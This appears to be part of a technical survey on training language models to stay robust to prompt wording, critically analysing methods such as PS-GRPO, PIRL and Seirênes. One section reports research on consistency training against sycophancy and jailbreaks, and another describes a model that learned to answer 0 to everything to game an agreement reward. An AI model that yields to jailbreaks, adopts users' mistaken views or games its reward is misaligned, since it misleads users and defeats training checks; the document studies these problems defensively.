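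Lu and colleagues tested the models every 20 steps and reported the best checkpoints, using the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoints and to score them. A run of 2,720 steps yields 136 sets of scores, so the highest is partly due to luck. The baselines had the same advantage, so this inflates all the scores more than it inflates PrAg-PO's lead. A longer run has more checkpoints to choose from, but if the noise were independent from one checkpoint to the next, doubling their number would raise the expected maximum by only about a quarter of a standard deviation of that noise.

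PrAg-PO also has two chances to beat DAPO with each model, because its average over benchmarks and its average over questions come from different checkpoints, while Lu's tables list only one checkpoint for DAPO. With the Qwen2.5-Math checkpoint from step 2,480 alone, PrAg-PO leads DAPO by 2.2 points in the average over questions and ties it at 44.1% in the average over benchmarks.

A few questions can also shift the average over benchmarks. AIME24 has 30 questions and OlympiadBench has 675, so each AIME24 question counts 22.5 times as much. With Qwen3-1.7B, PrAg-PO's best checkpoint by this average scored 33.3% on AIME24 and 75.0% on AMC23, which has 40 questions, while DAPO scored 26.7% and 70.0%. Two questions on each of these benchmarks account for PrAg-PO's whole 2.3-point lead. Over all 1,517 questions, the two models tied at 60.7%.

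The averages over questions are more reliable. If one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the random error in the difference between their scores would be about 1.1 points. PrAg-PO leads DAPO by 1.2 points with Qwen3, 2.2 with Qwen2.5-Math and 4.7 with the distilled model. On that assumption, chance could easily explain the Qwen3 lead but is unlikely to explain the distilled model's. The distilled model also gained 3 to 6 points on each of the three larger benchmarks.

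These calculations account only for chance in the choice of questions. The standard deviations in Lu's report come from testing the same checkpoint five times, and the report has no repeated training runs that would show how much scores vary by chance in training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with varied templates, the February version of the paper reports an average of 44.5% over benchmarks and 51.3% over questions. The May version reports 45.2% and 51.8%, with the GRPO and DAPO scores unchanged. If the method and settings were the same, a rerun can change the score by half a point or more.

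Scores also depended on the evaluation program. In the February version, one checkpoint got 28.2% on Minerva with the main program and 38.7% with the Qwen team's program. PrAg-PO's predecessor still beat DAPO under the Qwen team's program, by 0.6 points averaged over benchmarks and 1.9 points averaged over questions, so its lead doesn't depend on a single scoring program.

Comparisons with other teams' models are harder to interpret. Lu notes that PrAg-PO beat RePO, the strongest published result listed for Qwen3-1.7B, by more than 10 points. That is true of the average over benchmarks, where the gap is 15.6 points. But the researchers' own GRPO run was already 8.1 points ahead of RePO, so about half the gap is not due to varied templates.

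All three models are Qwen or built on it, and all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, although Lu describes them as covering different families. Shao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on a Qwen model, so the extra accuracy may partly depend on using Qwen.

### Were the test templates new to the model?

Only one of the experiments compares accuracy across templates. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under several templates at intervals during PrAg-PO training. Lu reports that the accuracies stayed close to their average and concludes that the model had become robust to changes in the prompt.

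The report doesn't name these templates or say they were held out from training. They were probably training templates, because the test was meant to rule out the possibility that a single "gold" prompt in the pool had produced most of the improvement. If so, the result shows that the model learned to work with all the prompts it was trained on, which is useful to a developer who knows in advance which prompts people will use. It doesn't show how well the model would perform with a new prompt.

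The test also lacks a comparison with single-template training. The scores of a model trained with DAPO on the default template might have varied just as little across the same prompts, especially since they all include an instruction to box the answer. Without scores for that model or for the model before training, we can't tell whether PrAg-PO reduced prompt sensitivity.

The test also doesn't settle the question about a gold prompt. The model could end training with similar accuracy under every template even if it learned most of its mathematics under just one. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different template each time.

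In one demonstration, the model had to raise each of the two complex numbers $(-1\pm i\sqrt{3})/2$ to the power 2022 and add the results. Both numbers are cube roots of 1, and 2022 is divisible by 3, so each power is 1 and the answer is 2. The model answered correctly under a free-form, a DeepSeek-style and a reflection template. Its mathematics was nearly the same each time, but it used tags only when the template asked for them and added a separate check under the reflection template. At least on this problem, the same model could follow three different layout instructions and still answer correctly, though all three templates came from families in the training pool.

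## Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

Training on varied prompts scores each response separately, so a wrong answer under one wording of a question doesn't affect the reward for a correct answer under another. A consistency objective instead compares the model's behaviour across several wordings and favours the same behaviour on all of them. The comparison doesn't require a known correct answer, so developers can also use it for open-ended questions and requests for advice.

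If a question has a correct answer, a model that gives it under every wording is already consistent. Rewarding agreement can therefore make a difference only while the model still gets some answers wrong, and the effect then depends on which answers it learns to give consistently.

### Paraphrased Set GRPO

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduced Paraphrased Set GRPO, or PS-GRPO. The researchers used it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Training on one question has five steps:

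1. A larger language model writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. The program retrieves documents for each paraphrase.
3. The model generates four rollouts for each paraphrase, 24 in all.
4. Each rollout earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the rollouts for the other five paraphrases.
5. The program converts these rewards into advantages, separately for each paraphrase, and updates the model.

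With $n$ paraphrases and $g$ rollouts for each, the reward for rollout $j$ of paraphrase $i$ is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)\,g}\sum_{u\neq i}\ \sum_{m=1}^{g}\operatorname{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the text of the rollout. The full calculation compares each of the 24 rollouts with 20 others. To save time, the researchers compared each rollout with only three, drawn from three different paraphrases.

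The advantages compare rollouts for the same paraphrase, so this reward can change the answer to a paraphrase only if that paraphrase's rollouts differ. Suppose all four rollouts for one paraphrase answer Berlin and all the rollouts for the others answer Paris. Under the full formula, the Berlin answers earn equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them.

The researchers used BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, as the similarity function. BLEU is quick to compute but doesn't measure meaning. With single-word matching, "The capital of France is Berlin" scores 0.83 against "The capital of France is Paris" because five of its six words match. The one-word answer "Paris" scores less than 0.01 against the same sentence because BLEU penalizes short texts.

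When reference answers were available, the researchers added an accuracy term:

$$r^{\text{final}}_{ij}=\alpha\, r_{ij}+\gamma\,\operatorname{Acc}(o_{ij},y^{*})$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the reference answer, $\operatorname{Acc}$ measures word overlap with it, and both weights were 1.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that a judge model considered consistent. Every paraphrase came with the same documents, so only the wording differed. The training reward included the accuracy term for the first four datasets but used agreement alone for the last two, which require longer answers.

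| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 77% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| HotpotQA | 37% | 45% | 71.9% | 88.2% |
| 2Wiki | 28% | 39% | 76.4% | 95.5% |
| MuSiQue | 8% | 23% | 69.7% | 92.7% |
| ELI5 | 74% | 78% | 74.2% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 59% | 68.2% | 75.5% |

The "before" columns describe a model with no training on the task, so part of the improvement may come from practice rather than from the agreement reward. A smaller experiment on TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-3B separates the two:

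| Reward | Accuracy | Consistency, same documents | Consistency, separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 89.5% | 81.8% |

The combination did best on every measure. It raised consistency by almost 9 points when each paraphrase retrieved its own documents, but by only 2 when the documents were held fixed. For this model, most of the benefit seems to have come from handling different documents rather than different wordings.

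The paper gives no margins of error. Most of its accuracy scores on the original questions are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test questions, and random error would then be about 5 points. The training also capped short answers at 16 tokens and long ones at 64, which leaves no room for a chain of reasoning. A developer applying the method to a reasoning model would have to choose between comparing whole responses, which would also reward similar reasoning, and comparing only final answers.

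The reward also depends on the paraphrases having the same meaning. In early tests, the paraphrasing model turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background, which can have a different answer. An agreement reward would push the model being trained to give both questions the same answer. The researchers reduced this problem on short questions by showing the paraphrasing model the correct answer. Before PS-GRPO training, accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% for the original questions, 36.4% for paraphrases written with the answer shown and 27.4% for paraphrases written without it.

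### When every paraphrase gives the same wrong answer

On MuSiQue, the trained Llama model gave consistent answers 93% of the time but correct ones only 23% of the time, so many of its consistent answers must have been wrong.

An agreement reward does not discourage a mistake that the model makes under every paraphrase. Suppose a question asks how much Maria pays for 3-euro cinema tickets for herself and four friends. The correct answer is 15 euros, but the model leaves out Maria's own ticket and answers 12 under all three paraphrases. Every rollout earns the maximum agreement reward, even though every answer is wrong.

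A correctness term can't help yet either, because every rollout earns zero for correctness, so the totals are still equal. It starts to matter once at least one rollout is correct. Suppose the model generates four rollouts for each of the three paraphrases. One rollout for the first paraphrase gives the correct answer, 15, and the other eleven rollouts give 12. The table shows the rewards within the first paraphrase's group, with a similarity of 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones.

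| Reward | Each answer of 12 | The answer of 15 | Advantage of the answer of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Agreement plus correctness, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement plus correctness, with double weight on correctness | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| Correctness, plus agreement for correct answers only | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |

When only one rollout is correct and every rollout for the other paraphrases makes the same mistake, rewarding agreement alone trains the model away from the correct answer. If agreement and correctness have equal weights, as in PS-GRPO, the two terms cancel out. This tie is an extreme case, because the correct answer would earn more reward than the wrong one if even one rollout for another paraphrase were also correct or made a different mistake.

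The last row of the table avoids the tie by giving wrong answers no credit for agreeing. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) applies a similar principle in ACRE, a method for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and video. ACRE keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and has the model choose again. The reward depends on both agreement and correctness. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by 2.2 points on video reasoning and 1.5 points on mathematics with images.

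Rewarding agreement can still raise accuracy when no reference answers are available. If the correct answer is 15, and 60% of the rollouts for other paraphrases answer 15 while 40% answer 12, a new answer of 15 gets a reward of 0.6 and a new answer of 12 gets 0.4. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, which may explain why the agreement-only reward raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 42.0% to 51.5%. If the percentages were reversed, training would make the wrong answer more likely.

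Researchers have studied this failure more closely with majority voting, a related reward for matching the most common answer to a single prompt. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. Agreement rose faster than it did in training with the correct answers, but without a matching rise in accuracy.

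*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case. After 846 training steps on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. In one response, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and earned the full reward because all the other rollouts had also answered 0.

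For the two datasets without an accuracy term, PS-GRPO added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty makes it harder for a model to settle on a stock answer, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right. The trained models showed no obvious collapse in tests. A model trained on Natural Questions kept the original model's 74% accuracy on ELI5 and answered more consistently there too.

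The researchers argue that a consistently wrong model is preferable to one that is wrong in contradictory ways, though they acknowledge that the consistent one may appear more authoritative. Contradictory answers can warn a user that something is wrong. If Maria's friend rephrases the question and gets 12 again, the repetition looks like confirmation.

### Comparing information content

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewarded a much looser kind of agreement. They wanted a model to give equally informative advice to men and women, and they measured the information in a response $r$ by its entropy, $H(r)$. The formula is the same as for a model's choice of the next token, with each symbol's share of the finished text in place of the token probabilities. A text that uses many different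 symbols about equally often therefore has higher entropy. For the responses $r^{(a)}$ and $r^{(b)}$ to two versions of a question, the reward combines high entropy with a small difference in entropy:

$$R=\alpha H_{\text{norm}}+\beta\left(1-\frac{\lvert H(r^{(a)})-H(r^{(b)})\rvert}{\text{largest gap}}\right),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

$H_{\text{norm}}$ is the entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first term discourages the model from becoming consistent by giving equally empty answers.

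The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about jobs and investment, with male and female versions of each. On the jobs questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On the investment questions, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

Neither of the original gaps was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so there may have been little inconsistency to remove. The results for individual questions also suggest this. Three of the 51 questions had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

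Answers with equal entropy can also give opposite advice. "Buy bonds, not shares" and "Buy shares, not bonds" contain the same symbols, so their entropy gap is zero and they receive the full consistency reward. The answers 12 and 15 also have equal entropy, since each consists of two different digits. PS-GRPO at least rewards shared words, whereas this method could leave opposite recommendations uncorrected.

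### Comparing a standard prompt with a guided one

Another kind of consistency reward compares the model's predictions as it reads the same response under two different prompts. *LenGuard-GPC* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this for spatial reasoning, where a model has to combine several pictures of a scene to answer a question such as which object is closer to the window. The standard prompt contains the pictures and the question, and the guided prompt adds one sentence of advice, which GPT-5.3-Chat wrote for each training problem.

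The model generates a response $y$ from the standard prompt only. The program then calculates, at each token, how the model's probabilities for the next token would differ if the prompt had included the advice:

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{\text{guided}},y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The divergence $D_t$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The total reward is

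$$r=\lambda_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}-0.005\sum_t D_t+\lambda_{\text{len}}\,r_{\text{len}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ covers correctness and format, and $r_{\text{len}}$ is a bonus for length. The bonus is needed because the divergence adds up over the response. At an average of 0.1 per token, a response of 300 tokens loses 0.15 and one of 150 tokens loses only 0.075, even if its reasoning is incomplete. The bonus starts at 0.25 for 160 tokens, rises to 0.30 at 360 and disappears above 768. If $\lambda_{\text{len}}$ is 1, the longer response gains 0.285 and the shorter one gains nothing, so the longer one comes out ahead.

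Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about 13,000 problems. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 51.4% before training, 55.3% with ordinary GRPO and 57.3% with the full method. On MMSI-Bench, one of the six, they also tested the consistency reward without the length bonus:

| Training | Accuracy on MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| GRPO | 32.2% |
| GRPO with the consistency reward | 33.5% |
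| GRPO with the consistency reward and length bonus | 36.1% |

Adding the length bonus raised accuracy twice as much as adding the consistency reward did. No run used only the length bonus, so it isn't clear how much the full method depends on comparing prompts. The full method took about 1.6 times as long to train as ordinary GRPO.

The guided prompt contains advice that the standard prompt lacks, so it is not a paraphrase. The method teaches the model to reason as if it had the advice, but Tao and colleagues didn't test whether accuracy varied less between wordings. The reward includes correctness, unlike one based only on agreement. But the penalty for ignoring bad advice has no fixed limit, so a poor hint could still lower the reward for a correct response.

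### Training on the response to a clean prompt

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used consistency training to make models ignore misleading text. They studied sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. Each training pair contains a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, the same request with a misleading cue added. For sycophancy, the cue might be "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

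They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. The original model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

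Activation consistency training (ACT) works on activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. It minimizes the squared difference between the activations for the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2$$

The second term comes from the original model and stays fixed during training. The average covers every layer $l$ and every token $t$ in the ending that the two prompts share, so ACT doesn't need a response.

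The researchers tested four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. Both methods raised the rate at which the Gemma models resisted sycophancy by about 10 to 15 points, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini was already fairly resistant and improved less.

BCT was much better than ACT at stopping jailbreaks, but it made Gemini less helpful. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 68% to 3% with BCT and to 52% with ACT. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73% with BCT and to 95% with ACT. Typical users make few such requests, so the loss in everyday use would probably be smaller. Irpan and colleagues also expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the loss.

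Both methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it answers 12 to the clean question about Maria's tickets, BCT teaches it to answer 12 to the wrapped one. For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers kept only examples where the model had refused the clean request. Without such a filter, consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened existing forms of misalignment.

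Reasoning models add another difficulty because the response they are trained to copy includes a chain of reasoning. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tested consistency training on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. In the supervised version, some example responses had no separate reasoning section, so one model learned to skip its reasoning and its performance collapsed.

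### What should stay the same

Some changes to a prompt should change the response. If a user adds "Answer in one word" to the question about France, the response should be just "Paris". A model that wrote the same paragraph under both prompts would be consistent but would ignore the request. Each method therefore depends on what it compares and how developers choose the prompts.

| Method | What the objective holds fixed | What may vary | How developers choose the prompts |
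|---|---|---|---|
| PS-GRPO | The words of the answer | The wording of the question and the documents | A language model writes paraphrases |
| Information consistency | The entropy of the response | The advice itself | People pair questions that differ only in gender |
| Guided-prompt consistency | The probabilities of the next token | The presence of advice in the prompt | A language model writes advice for each problem |
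| BCT | The whole response | The misleading cue | People choose kinds of cue to ignore |
| ACT | The activations at the end of the prompt | The misleading cue | People choose kinds of cue to ignore |

None of these objectives by itself distinguishes a distraction from an instruction in the added text. If a developer used BCT with "Answer in one word" as the added text, the model would learn to ignore that instruction. PS-GRPO would have a similar problem if one paraphrase asked for a single word, because the BLEU score between "Paris" and a full sentence giving the same answer is close to zero.

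For reasoning models with a verifier, a developer can avoid this by comparing extracted answers instead of whole responses. `\boxed{C}` and `((C))` both become C, so they count as agreement. A separate format reward checks that each response follows its own prompt. Without it, the model may learn to ignore the requested layout, as happened in one PrAg-PO experiment. Length can also have its own check, so the short and long answers about France both earn full reward.

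When ACRE moves Paris from option C to option A, a model that chose Paris has to change its answer from C to A to stay consistent. Rewarding it for repeating C would train it to choose a position, so the reward has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters.

Personal details are harder to classify. Prabhune and colleagues treat gender as irrelevant to questions about jobs and investment, but they note that medical advice should take account of age or pregnancy. Training a model to give the same medical advice whether or not a prompt mentions a pregnancy would teach it to ignore something that matters. Irpan and colleagues likewise warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and their tests covered only some of the ways this could happen. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) also points out that a model can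 learn to follow fewer cues without learning which ones it should follow.

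## Training against adversarially chosen prompts

A consistency objective compares whatever paraphrases a developer supplies, and the model may already handle most of them. Adversarial training instead uses a procedure called the adversary to search for prompt changes that make the model fail. The model trains on the changed prompts, and the search then repeats on the updated model.

### The worst-case objective

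Tang and colleagues, who proved that two models can earn the same training reward and still differ on an unseen format, also propose an objective that would tell the two apart. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of prompt changes that preserve a problem's meaning, and let $r_\theta(x,\tau)$ be the model's average reward on problem $x$ after change $\tau$. Training should maximize the reward under the least favourable change:

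$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\ r_\theta(x,\tau)\Bigr]$$

Multi-template training replaces the minimum with an average over a pool of $K$ templates:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_\theta(x,\tau_k)\Bigr]$$

The two objectives can prefer different models:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
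| A | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

A performs better on average, but B performs better in the worst case. If users rarely write anything like prompt 3, A is the better model for them, so worst-case performance is not always the right objective.

The minimum in the formula applies to each problem separately. The model in the earlier example scored 78% under each of two prompts but missed different questions. Its worst-case accuracy is only 56%, because it missed 44 of the 100 questions under one prompt or the other.

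Errors in the set of prompts also matter more in a worst-case search than in an average. The language model that wrote paraphrases for PS-GRPO turned a question about nationality into one about ethnic background. The altered question counts for one sixth of an average over six paraphrases, but a worst-case search would tend to select it because a sensible answer to it doesn't match the reference answer.

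If the pool is small, a program could try every prompt. With PrAg-PO's 13 templates and eight rollouts for each, that would take 104 rollouts per problem instead of eight. The lowest score would also be partly due to chance. If the model solved a problem 75% of the time under every template, the lowest of the 13 observed success rates would average about 48%.

There are far too many equivalent prompts to try one by one. A program can't search them by following a gradient either, since no word lies halfway between "select" and "choose". A developer also can't simply ask a strong language model for the worst paraphrase. According to *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), the developer has little control over how far such a paraphrase lies from the original in the model's internal representation.

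That paper's method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, searches instead for a "continuous paraphrase", a perturbation of the numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt. An inner loop alternates between adjusting the perturbation and adjusting a multiplier that enforces a constraint on it. An outer loop then holds the perturbation fixed and trains the model to predict the text of its training examples despite it.

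### How PIRL perturbs an instruction

Tang and colleagues use a similar search in reinforcement learning. Their method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), changes the embeddings of the instruction, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The image, the question and the correct answer stay the same. Training works as follows:

1. For each problem, the program draws one of five templates.
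2. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, initially zero, to the instruction's embeddings, and the model generates four responses.
3. The adversary moves $\delta$ in the direction that should lower the reward. If $\delta$ exceeds a fixed length, the program scales it back.
4. After four rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model generates 16 responses to the perturbed prompt.
5. The program updates the model four times on these responses, then searches for new perturbations.

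The direction in step 3 comes from comparing each response's reward $R_i$ with the average reward $\bar R_{-i}$ of the other three:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bigl(\bar R_{-i}-R_i\bigr)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\delta)$$

If the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the terms in brackets are −1, −1, +0.33 and +1.67. The perturbation therefore moves towards making the worst response more likely and the two best ones less likely. If all four rewards are equal, it doesn't move.

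The maximum length of $\delta$ is 10% of the median length of the instruction's embeddings. Four steps at the published step size of 0.00005 can reach that maximum only if the gradients' average length is at least 5,000 times the maximum, so the search may often have stopped well short of it. The search finds a bad perturbation near the original prompt, but not necessarily the worst one.

A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real text, because each token in the vocabulary has one embedding and a point a short distance away usually belongs to no token. The perturbation also leaves the number and order of the tokens unchanged, so it can't turn a short instruction into a long one or move the instruction to the other side of the question. Tang and colleagues describe the perturbation as a practical substitute for rewording and leave a search over real substitutions to future work.

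The adversary never changes the required answer format either. If the original prompt requires a boxed answer, the verifier still checks for one after the perturbation, so the model can practice the `((C))` format only on the five ordinary templates.

### The consistency loss and the three-level reward

PIRL adds a consistency loss that keeps the model's predictions under the perturbed prompt close to those under the clean one:

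$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{perturbed}},y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}},y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The program treats the predictions on the clean prompt as fixed, so the update changes only the predictions on the perturbed prompt. LenGuard-GPC summed a similar divergence over the response, which gave the model an incentive to shorten its responses, and needed a bonus to counter this. PIRL removes the incentive by dividing the divergence by the number of tokens $T$.

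As with BCT, a wrong answer under the clean prompt carries over to the other prompt, and only the reward favours the correct one.

The reward has three main levels: +1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a response with no answer in that format. The table shows the rewards for a group of four responses to the France question when the prompt asks for a boxed letter.

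| End of the response | Three-level reward | Advantage | Advantage under a strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{C}` (Paris) | +1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| `\boxed{B}` (Berlin) | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| `((C))` (Paris) | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| `((B))` (Berlin) | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

Unlike the strict verifier, the new reward distinguishes a wrong answer from a format failure. But it scores Berlin in a box higher than Paris in double brackets, and in this group the update would make the boxed Berlin more likely.

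The reward includes a small semantic score to distinguish the last two rows. A separate model that judges whether one text follows from another rates each response from 0 to 1. This rating is weighted by 0.01, so it can never outweigh a difference between the three levels.

The program weakens that guarantee when it calculates the advantages. It standardizes the three-level rewards and the semantic scores separately within each group before adding them, so the 0.01 no longer limits the influence of the semantic score. A second weight limits it instead, but the paper's list of training settings omits its value.

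Tang and colleagues designed the reward to keep format from outweighing correctness, but the three levels alone give format more influence. In the earlier example, where half the answers are correct and 20% have the right format, correctness accounts for 56% of the reward variance under the strict verifier but 12% with the three levels, because the −1 widens the gap between formatted and unformatted responses. The paper proves that the semantic score keeps this share above a minimum that doesn't depend on format, but with a weight of 0.01, that minimum is at most 0.0025%.

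### Which parts of PIRL reduce the drop

Tang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to find out which ones matter. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, under the training template and under varied templates with the same meaning.

| Training | Training template | Varied templates | Difference |
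|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with one template | 44.2% | 41.9% | −2.3 points |
| One template, new reward and adversary | 44.3% | 43.4% | −0.9 |
| Five templates and new reward | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.0 |
| Five templates, new reward and adversary (full PIRL) | 44.5% | 45.1% | +0.6 |

Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the researchers treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive. By that standard, both versions with five templates are better than GRPO, but the 0.6-point difference between them is inconclusive. The experiment therefore does not establish that adding the adversary improves on varied templates and the new reward alone.

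The second row is also inconclusive. Without varied templates, the adversary and the new reward together reduced the drop by 1.4 points, just inside the inconclusive range. No run used the adversary alone.

Ordinary templates probably account for most of the improvement. In the paper's main comparison, GRPO with the same five templates and the usual reward lost about 0.6 points on these exam questions, which is 1.7 points better than GRPO with one template. The new reward and the adversary together added another 1.2 points.

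A separate test provides some evidence that the adversary helps. The researchers trained versions of PIRL that perturbed the image, the instruction or both. Perturbing the instruction produced most of the robustness to reworded prompts, while robustness to altered images required perturbing the images. Adversarial training may therefore help with the kind of change used in training, even if the ablation was too noisy to detect the benefit.

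Tang and colleagues accept this limit and call the reward and the adversary "principled additions with no detectable cost", meaning no detectable loss of accuracy. But the adversary made training about 25% slower than plain GRPO. A developer who already trains on several templates would be accepting that noticeable slowdown for a benefit that the experiment couldn't confirm.

### A model that writes its own misleading hints

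Other adversaries write real text. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles with the same weights, using a role prompt to select between them. The adversary writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and the reasoner solves the problem with the hint attached.

A misleading hint for the problem about Maria's cinema tickets might be "There are four friends, so multiply the ticket price by four". The number of friends is right, but the hint leaves out Maria's own ticket.

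For each problem, the model generates three kinds of response:

1. Eight solutions to the original problem.
2. Two misleading hints.
3. Eight solutions to the problem with each hint, 16 in all.

The adversary's reward for a hint $h$ is the success rate on the clean problem $q$ minus the success rate with the hint:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(q,h)=\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h)$$

If the model solves Maria's problem in six of eight clean attempts and two of eight attempts with the hint, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Other combinations pay less:

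| Case | Clean success | Success with the hint | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint misleads the model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The model resists the hint | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The problem is very hard | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| The problem is too hard to solve at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hint accidentally helps | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

The reward can never exceed the clean success rate. A hint followed by eight failures on a very hard problem therefore earns little, because the model would probably have failed anyway. A hint can earn a large reward only on a problem the model can usually solve, where a failure is stronger evidence of the hint's effect.

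The reward is still noisy. If the true success rate is 75% with and without the hint, the measured difference between two sets of eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.22 from chance alone. One of the paper's examples shows the same problem. The correct answer is 279, and the hint suggests a false shortcut. Zhang and colleagues classify the response as misled, but it rejected the hint and reached 271 because it left out the numbers 1 to 8.

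GRPO's usual normalization would not suit the adversary because, with only two hints per problem, it would turn any difference between their rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. By default, Zhang and colleagues use the raw reward instead, so a hint that lowers success by 0.5 gets four times the weight of one that lowers it by 0.125.

The reasoner is trained with GRPO, with separate groups of solutions for the clean problem and for each hint, so each solution is compared only with others written for the same prompt. The clean group keeps the original task in training, because the aim is to improve the model on ordinary problems as well as on problems with misleading hints.

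### Accuracy without hints

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints. The table gives average accuracy. The DAPO runs had the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% | 10.2 points |
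| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 7.2 |

The last column includes everything that reinforcement learning contributed, so the lead over DAPO (5.9, 5.5 and 3.8 points) is a better estimate of what the hints added. Dr. GRPO, another GRPO variant, reached 53.7% with Qwen3-4B, which reduces the lead for that model to 4.3 points.

Seirênes beat DAPO with every model on every benchmark, including two competitions held after the models were released, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain its lead. However, all three models are from the Qwen family, and random rewards have also raised the accuracy of a Qwen model. The comparison with DAPO partly controls for this, since both methods started from the same models.

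### Extra computation and fixed hints

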